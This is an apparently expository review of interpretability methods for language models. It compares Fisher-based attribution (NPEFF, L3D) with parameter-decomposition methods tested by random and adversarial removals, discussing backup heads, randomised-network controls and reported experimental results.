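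Language models behave somewhat like this. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes factual recall experiments in which disabling one attention layer made another increase its effect. Researchers had already found similar "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small. This is puzzling because the model never loses a layer in normal use, so the protection seems to waste parameters.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the compensation by subtraction. If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, and replacing the head's output with one from an unrelated prompt lowers that score by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. The difference can also be negative for a helpful head, when the score falls by more than the head's direct contribution, which suggests that later parts of the model work less well without the head rather than compensating for it.

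*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing parts already act as counterweights in the intact model, so "repair" is the wrong word for what they do, since it implies a reaction to the damage. Part of its evidence comes from a task in which the model must complete a sentence by choosing correctly between two names. Seven of the heads that the method could reach followed its rule for how an effect varies with the strength of the ablation, and all seven were counterweights.

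The disagreement matters for Fisher attribution because a gradient measures the effect of a small change after it has passed through all the later layers. The gradient therefore includes a counterweight that is always active and responds in proportion, which gives the net effect of 0.2, but it excludes a backup that switches on only after serious damage, which gives the full 0.5. Predicted divergence is proportional to the square of the effect, so the two accounts differ by a factor of about six. A researcher could test which applies by reducing a head's output by 5%, then 10%, and so on to zero, and checking whether the compensation appears from the start.

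NPEFF does fairly well when several paths are active at once, because one direction can include parameters from all of them. It can't find a backup path from examples on which that path is inactive. Removing parts of the model in groups is a more reliable way to look for backup paths, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of parts.

### What an untrained network would give

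For the logistic model, the matrix is p(1 − p)xxᵀ. Only the factor p(1 − p) depends on the weights, and rescaling removes it, leaving xxᵀ/‖x‖². For a given set of inputs, NPEFF would therefore get the same data from a trained logistic model as from an untrained one, and its components would reflect only the dataset, not what the model had learned.

Deeper networks aren't this extreme, because the inputs to their later layers depend on what they have learned. But much of the effect remains. For a layer that processes its input a once and receives the error signal e, the inner product of two gradients is

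(a · a′)(e · e′)

Two sentences that share most of their words enter the network as similar vectors, even with random embeddings, because each word has the same vector in both. Layers with random weights tend to preserve such similarities, much as a random projection does. The error signals pass back through the same weights and are often similar too. An untrained network's gradients can therefore group paraphrases together.

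Neither version of the NPEFF paper reports the obvious control, which is to randomise the network's weights, repeat the whole procedure and compare the results. Without it, the evidence from the theme ratings is incomplete. The same is true of the KL ratios, since a random network could also have directions that affect one group of similar inputs more than the rest.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, using the trained models, the same models before training, and versions whose weights they had replaced with noise of the same mean and variance. In another control, they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so that no token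 had a stable representation.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text activated the feature. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control with unstable word vectors scored close to chance. So the scores depended on consistent structure in the text, but hardly on whether the network had learned anything from it.

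The result has exceptions. The randomised versions scored relatively poorly for smaller models such as Pythia-70m, and earlier studies of one-layer transformers and chess-playing models had found clear differences between trained and randomised networks. Heap and colleagues also found a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased from layer to layer. In randomised networks it tended to be lower and didn't increase, which suggests that their features respond to only one or a few words. They allow that the autoencoders may be describing a random network accurately, since even a random network preserves structure in its input. They conclude that a high score isn't enough to show that a feature reflects learned computation.

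These experiments used activations, and gradients might behave differently. Repeating them for NPEFF on SST2 would take less than a day on one graphics card. The most informative comparison would be between the sentiment classifier that Matena and Raffel built from zero-shot components and one built the same way from a randomised network. If the second did nearly as well, most of the first one's accuracy would come from the wording of the reviews and the labels used to set the votes.

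Another test in the 2023 preprint also needs a baseline of this kind. Matena and Raffel applied TCAV, a method that checks whether a concept affects a model's predictions, to the components of their language-inference model. TCAV represents the concept by a direction that separates the activations of chosen examples, here a component's top 32, from those of random ones. It then measures how often a small move in that direction raises the probability of a given class. After 500 repetitions, every component had a highly significant result for at least one class (p < 10⁻²³), as did every cluster from a simple grouping of the model's activations. Because all the components and clusters passed, the test can't show that one set of groups is better than the other, and the preprint doesn't report how often randomly chosen groups pass.

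### A direction is not an algorithm

Even if a model's Fisher matrices were large where it uses its weights, its units were natural, and its components vanished when someone randomised it, a component would identify only a direction in the model's parameters that matters for a group of examples. Describing the model's algorithm requires saying what it computes at each step and how it would treat inputs outside the group.

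The logistic models with weights (3, 3) and (6, 0) both give (1, 1) a score of 6, so their matrices for this input are identical. But the first model adds its two inputs while the second uses only x₁, so (1, −1) gets a score of 0 from the first and 6 from the second. NPEFF can't distinguish the models even with more examples, because after rescaling they have the same matrix for each input. The norms and predictions do differ, but the decomposition doesn't use them.

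Matena and Raffel distinguish sensitivity from use in the 2026 version, both in their broader impact statement and in their discussion of the circuits (sets of connected parts that together carry out a computation) that may correspond to components. They made a stronger claim in their 2023 preprint, where they wrote that NPEFF "can pinpoint what part of the model performs certain computations" because its matrices cover the whole network.

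Their case study of component 1040 fits the more cautious version. It showed which wordings raise the coefficient, but not how the model gets from the word "favorite" to the topic "Entertainment & Music". There could be several mechanisms, as in the gradient clusters that Marks and colleagues examined. Even with two weights, telling one procedure from another takes a different kind of experiment, such as setting the second weight to zero. This changes the prediction for (1, 1) by 0.039 in the model that adds its inputs, and by nothing in the model that ignores x₂.

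## Attribution by removing parameters

Setting a weight to zero shows whether a prediction depends on it, which a gradient alone can't show. Several recent methods build on this test by splitting a network's parameters into parts and looking for the smallest set of parts that reproduces the model's output on each input. Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) looks for similar parts but uses gradients.

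### Gradients towards another prediction

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey pair each example with another chosen at random. They measure the divergence between the model's outputs on the two examples and take its gradient with respect to the parameters, holding the output on the random example fixed.

A prediction's KL divergence from itself has zero slope, so describing it takes the second-order Fisher matrix. Its divergence from a different output usually has a nonzero slope, so an ordinary gradient is enough. If q is the second output, the gradient of KL(q ‖ p) is

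−Σ q(y) g(y)

This is a weighted sum of the vectors g(y) that make up F(x), so L3D's gradients for an input contain only parameter directions that are also in its Fisher matrix. But L3D weights the vectors differently. In the logistic model with weights (3, 3), the Fisher matrix for the input (1, 1) is tiny because the model is 99.75% sure. If q is 50/50, each entry of L3D's gradient is still about 0.5. Each entry would be only 0.015 if q came second in the KL divergence instead of first.

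L3D then learns two linear maps. The first turns each gradient into one coefficient per shared direction. The second rebuilds the gradients from the largest tenth of the coefficients in a batch. The coefficients can be negative, unlike NPEFF's.

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on toy networks whose correct decomposition they knew. One had ten inputs, ten outputs and only five hidden units, so it had to reuse weights across inputs. Each output was a fixed weighted sum of the inputs. L3D found one direction per input, with a reconstruction error of 6.4%, and the weightings recovered from these directions closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92). On a deeper network that squared each of five inputs, the error was 32%. They attribute much of this error to keeping only a tenth of the coefficients, which with five directions leaves fewer than one per example on average. Moving the parameters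 along one of these directions still mainly changed the corresponding output.

They also decomposed one attention layer of tiny-stories-8M, a small language model trained on simple stories, into 100 directions. The error was 40%, but most of the directions had a recognisable theme. For example, one mattered most after the words "Once upon" and another after "Thank". The error for one block of a small image classifier was 23%, but 40% of the directions were never active and many of the others were harder to interpret. Chrisman and colleagues describe these results as primarily qualitative, and their perturbation tests cover only the toy networks.

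L3D's gradient, like the Fisher matrix, can be large for a weight that is zero, so L3D doesn't distinguish the weights a model uses from those its output is only sensitive to.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition closes this gap by making its parts out of the existing weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It writes the parameters θ as a sum of components, each as long as θ itself, and trains the components to meet three requirements:

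- They add up to the original parameters.
- On any one input, as few of them as possible are enough to reproduce the model's output.
- Each is simple, meaning that its weight matrices have low rank and it spans few layers.

If the only inputs to the logistic model with weights (3, 3) are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the weights can be split into the components (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the model needs only one of them for each input. If the only input were (1, 1), the single component (3, 3) would be enough. The decomposition therefore depends on the data as well as the network. If both weights were zero, the model would need no components for any input, even though the entries of the Fisher matrix for (1, 1) are largest when the weights are zero.

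To train the components, the program uses gradients to estimate how much each one affects the output on a given input. It adds up only the components with the largest estimates, runs the model with the sum as its parameters, and adjusts the components to bring the result closer to the original output. The choice of components still depends on gradients, so saturation can make it wrong, but running the model without the other components checks it directly.

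Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with a small error. One network computes more functions than it has neurons, and another spreads its functions over several layers. The method would need a lot of memory and compute for a language model, because each component takes up as much memory as the whole model and the attribution step needs one backward pass per output.

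*Stochastic parameter decomposition*, by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), is more practical. It splits each weight matrix W into rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

A subcomponent reads one direction of a layer's input, v_c, and writes to one direction of its output, u_c. A second network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). At every training step, the program multiplies each subcomponent by a random strength between its importance and 1, so a subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The program trains the decomposition to keep the output unchanged under these random strengths, while a penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

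Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied this method to GPT-2 Small using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents. Two of these, in the first layer, were specific to Bryant's name, and one was specific to Woods's. Suppressing the directions in the original weights that matched one athlete's subcomponents made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other sentence. The edited model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf.

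Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the network stores these facts. Both Hase and colleagues and Wang and Veitch showed that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored. A decomposition trained on two sentences also has only two outputs to preserve, so, as Christensen and Smith point out, training can add new computation to components that are otherwise unneeded. They try to prevent this by replacing only a random subset of the layers at a time.

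### Why the rest must be removable in any combination

Removing all the unneeded parts at once and checking that the output stays the same can miss parts that affect the prediction. Suppose the logistic model has weights (3, −3) and the input is (1, 1). The two contributions cancel, so the prediction is 50/50. Removing both weights leaves it at 50/50, so both would count as unused under this test. But removing only the second moves the prediction to about 95/5, a KL divergence of 0.86. If the unneeded parts must be removable in any combination without changing the output, both weights count as used.

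*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme failure. Someone could invent a separate component for each training example that reproduces the model's output on that example, then add one last component to make the sum equal the original weights. Using only the matching component for each example would reproduce every output perfectly, but the components would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. The stricter rule excludes this decomposition because leaving some of the other components switched on would spoil the output.

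The stricter rule also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. If one set of components is enough to reproduce the output for one input, and another set is enough for a second input, the two sets together should reproduce both outputs. Researchers could then use explanations of single predictions to explain a whole behaviour.

The rule doesn't fully solve the problem of backup paths. In the model whose score is the larger of 3x₁ and 2.9x₂, removing both weights changes the prediction for (1, 1), so at least one of them must count as important. But keeping either one is enough to leave the prediction almost unchanged. Since the method is designed to mark few parts as important, it would mark only one, and that one could well be the backup, because keeping the backup alone changes the prediction by only 0.0002.

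### Random and adversarial removals

Random removals mostly test the average case. Suppose 100 subcomponents count as unimportant on some input, and half of them raise the score of a logistic model by 0.1 while the other half lower it by 0.1. If each is kept at a random strength between 0 and 1, these effects largely cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.3. If an adversary removes only the subcomponents that lower the score, it rises by 5. For a prediction that starts at 50/50, the KL divergence is about 0.01 with random removals and 1.8 with adversarial ones.

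Bushnaq and colleagues found this weakness in practice. When they trained a decomposition with random removals alone, an adversary could find combinations of removals that made the decomposition's output worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, keeps the random removals and adds a search for harmful ones. During training, it adjusts the strengths by gradient ascent to damage the output as much as the importances allow, and trains the decomposition to withstand this.

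Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, however. A network that stores more circuits in its weights than it has neurons will have many inactive circuits, each adding a little random interference. An adversary could line up this interference, as in the example above, even though the network isn't using those circuits. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same strengths for every example in a batch, so that it can exploit systematic flaws but not noise specific to one input.

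The choice of test can greatly change an explanation. In one case study, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of subcomponents that preserves a model's prediction of the closing bracket after "< u , v". When they set every subcomponent to its importance value, 14 were enough, but this set failed completely under adversarial removal. For a similar prediction two tokens earlier, they selected a set using adversarial removals, and it had 162 subcomponents.

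### Decomposing a 67-million-parameter language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer language model they had trained on varied text. They decomposed its 24 non-embedding weight matrices, which contain about 28 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, about 10,000 were in use at the end of training. On average, a token position needed 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of those in use.

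The table shows the model's prediction loss with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the percentage of the original training compute that would have produced an equally good model.

| Subcomponents in place | Loss | Training compute matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random strengths between importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
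| Only those with nonzero importance, at full strength | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each with its importance as its strength | 2.99 | 9.4% |

The important subcomponents alone reproduce much of the model's behaviour. Loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, so the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about a fifth. But the original model reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8% of its training, so what it learned later is largely missing from these subcomponents.

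The adversarial results are worse. After 20 steps of search, the adversary produces a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model, rising to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the last two results are far worse than uniform guessing. Some combinations of the subcomponents labelled unimportant therefore can't be removed safely, even with the same strengths across a batch. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and that they don't know how robust explanations must be before they can safely be combined.

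They compared their parameter decomposition with transcoders, which are trained to imitate a layer's computation using a few active features. When they replaced all four MLPs, the parts of each layer that process tokens separately, the decomposition gave a lower loss than transcoders trained in the usual way with the same number of active units. Transcoders trained directly on the model's output sometimes did better, adding as little as 0.18 to the loss, compared with 0.32–0.42 for the decomposition. But some of them added about 3 when tested with a different kind of input than they were trained on. The decomposition stayed within 0.32–0.42, which suggests that its subcomponents depend less on compensating for each other's errors.

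### How interpretable and how stable the parts are

Bushnaq and colleagues measured interpretability by asking a language model to pick out one "intruder" text, on which a subcomponent wasn't important, from several on which it was. When they ignored importances below 0.1, the subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features and better than features trained on the studied model's output. This shows that the texts on which a subcomponent is important have something in common, but a randomised network would be a useful further comparison, as it would for NPEFF's themes.

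Removing a subcomponent gives more direct evidence of its role. In the bracket example, the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one of two subcomponents in the later layers lowers this to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. Some of the lost probability goes to other closing symbols, so the two subcomponents seem to help the model choose the right kind of bracket.

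Removing a subcomponent can have a large effect even when it has no such specific role. Removing a third subcomponent, in the last attention layer, also destroys the prediction, but Bushnaq and colleagues think this is probably because the subcomponent sets the typical size of the activations. Setting part of a network to zero can give later layers inputs outside the range they normally handle.

The decomposition seems to avoid feature splitting, in which a method given more features divides broad ones into many narrow ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted by a different criterion from the one that gave 10,000). By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. NPEFF's error didn't indicate a natural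 number of components either.

A second test of splitting is less convincing. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the share of parts in a small decomposition that had more than one match in a larger one, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. The share was 2.7% for subcomponents and 57.0% for transcoder features. But subcomponents don't match well even between runs of the same size. When only the random seed changed, the average similarity between a subcomponent's write direction and its closest counterpart in another run was 0.48. With so few good matches, multiple matches are bound to be rare.

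For whole subcomponents, which combine a read and a write direction, the average similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Different runs of the method therefore produce roughly the same number of parts, but not the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a statement like "this prediction uses subcomponent 2359" partly describes the training run that produced the decomposition.

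### An edit by hand

Subcomponent 2359 of one matrix in the third layer is active at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues replaced its write direction with the direction that raises the score of "o", so that the model would predict "o" next and produce a surprised face. They tried several strengths and left the read direction unchanged.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with LoRA adapters trained for the same purpose. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby tokens less than the hand edit did, but disturbed the rest of the model's behaviour more. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. They describe the task as cherry-picked, because the model has a few subcomponents that deal only with emoticons.

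The hand edit, which needed no further training, shows that the decomposition can predict the effect of a specific change to the weights. But the edit creates the new behaviour by pointing the subcomponent at the letter "o", and a similar change to another direction active on the same tokens might also work. The edit therefore isn't strong evidence that the model originally used this subcomponent to choose emoticons. Removing the subcomponent and checking how the emoticon predictions change would test that better.

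### When the average hides a dependence

Methods that remove low-curvature weights choose what to remove once for the whole dataset. For example, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo et al., 2025) removes weight directions along which the loss has low average curvature. The dataset Fisher matrix measures this kind of average sensitivity.

A low average divergence can mean that no input depends on a direction or that a few inputs depend on it heavily. Suppose that removing one direction causes a KL divergence of 0.5 on one input in a thousand and none on the others, while removing a second causes a divergence of 0.002 on every input. The averages are 0.0005 and 0.002, so a method that ranks directions by average divergence would remove the first, although the rare input depends on it 250 times as much as on the second.

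This is a sensible way to find parameters that can be removed with little harm to the model's average performance. To explain a rare prediction, a researcher needs the Fisher matrix for that input or a removal test on it.

### Comparing the families

Fisher attribution describes how a prediction responds to small parameter changes in any direction, including directions in which the model currently has no weight, while parameter decomposition describes which of the existing weights are enough to reproduce the prediction. In the table, "parts" are pieces of the original weights.

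| Method | What it attributes a prediction to | Evidence of use | Main cost | Largest model tried | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | Directions to which the prediction is sensitive | Selective effects of perturbations | Backward passes for every example | A SmolLM2 model with more than 360 million parameters | Inactive backups, and how much weight lies along a direction |
| L3D | Directions that move the output towards or away from other outputs | Perturbations of toy networks | A gradient for every pair of examples, and two learned maps | One layer of tiny-stories-8M | Inactive backups, and how much weight lies along a direction |
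| Attribution-based decomposition | Parts that can span several layers | Running the model with only a few parts | Each part is as large as the model | Toy networks | Parts whose gradients understate their effect |
| Stochastic decomposition | Rank-one parts of single matrices | Random removals | Training the parts and an importance network | GPT-2 Small, on two sentences | Harmful combinations that random removal rarely finds |
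| Adversarial decomposition | Rank-one parts of single matrices | Random and adversarial removals | A large importance network and a search for harmful removals | A whole 67-million-parameter model, apart from its embeddings | Which of two interchangeable paths the model normally uses |

The removal test also depends less on how the parameters are scaled. Rescaling a ReLU network's layers without changing its function can completely alter Fisher similarities, but removing the corresponding part of the weights has the same effect on the output in the original and rescaled networks. Training may still reintroduce some dependence on scale, because the adversarial method penalises the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of their parts.

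The methods' compute requirements are hard to compare because they arise at different stages. NPEFF uses most of its compute on backward passes, and each new example needs its own. Adversarial decomposition uses most of its compute in training. Judging by its published dimensions, its importance network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it explains. The network processed 13 billion tokens in training, a quarter of the number used to train the original model. Training compute is usually estimated as proportional to parameters times tokens, so the importance network alone took about twice as much compute as the original model. Once trained, it can estimate the importances for a new text without a backward pass.

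NPEFF's perturbations test how selective a component's effects are, but not whether the model uses the component. Removal tests measure dependence more directly, but their conclusions hold only for the combinations tried, and the adversarial results show that an untested combination can fail badly. Even a fully robust decomposition would leave out part of the explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues note that their diagrams show how strongly subcomponents influence each other but not what functions they compute together, so the diagrams alone can't reproduce the model's output.

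None of these works applies Fisher attribution and a removal method to the same model. Chrisman and colleagues compare L3D with NPEFF without running an experiment, and Bushnaq and colleagues compare their method with transcoders. Mayner's informal test comes closest, but it compares ways of grouping parts rather than ways of finding them.

Bushnaq and colleagues' language model would suit a direct comparison of the two methods, because its decomposed matrices have less than a tenth as many parameters as SmolLM2-360M. A researcher could run NPEFF on the model's predictions, take each component's top examples, and check whether the subcomponents that are important on those examples overlap with the component's direction. Where the methods disagreed, the researcher could remove the subcomponents, perturb the model along the direction, and see which method better predicts its behaviour on new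 examples.
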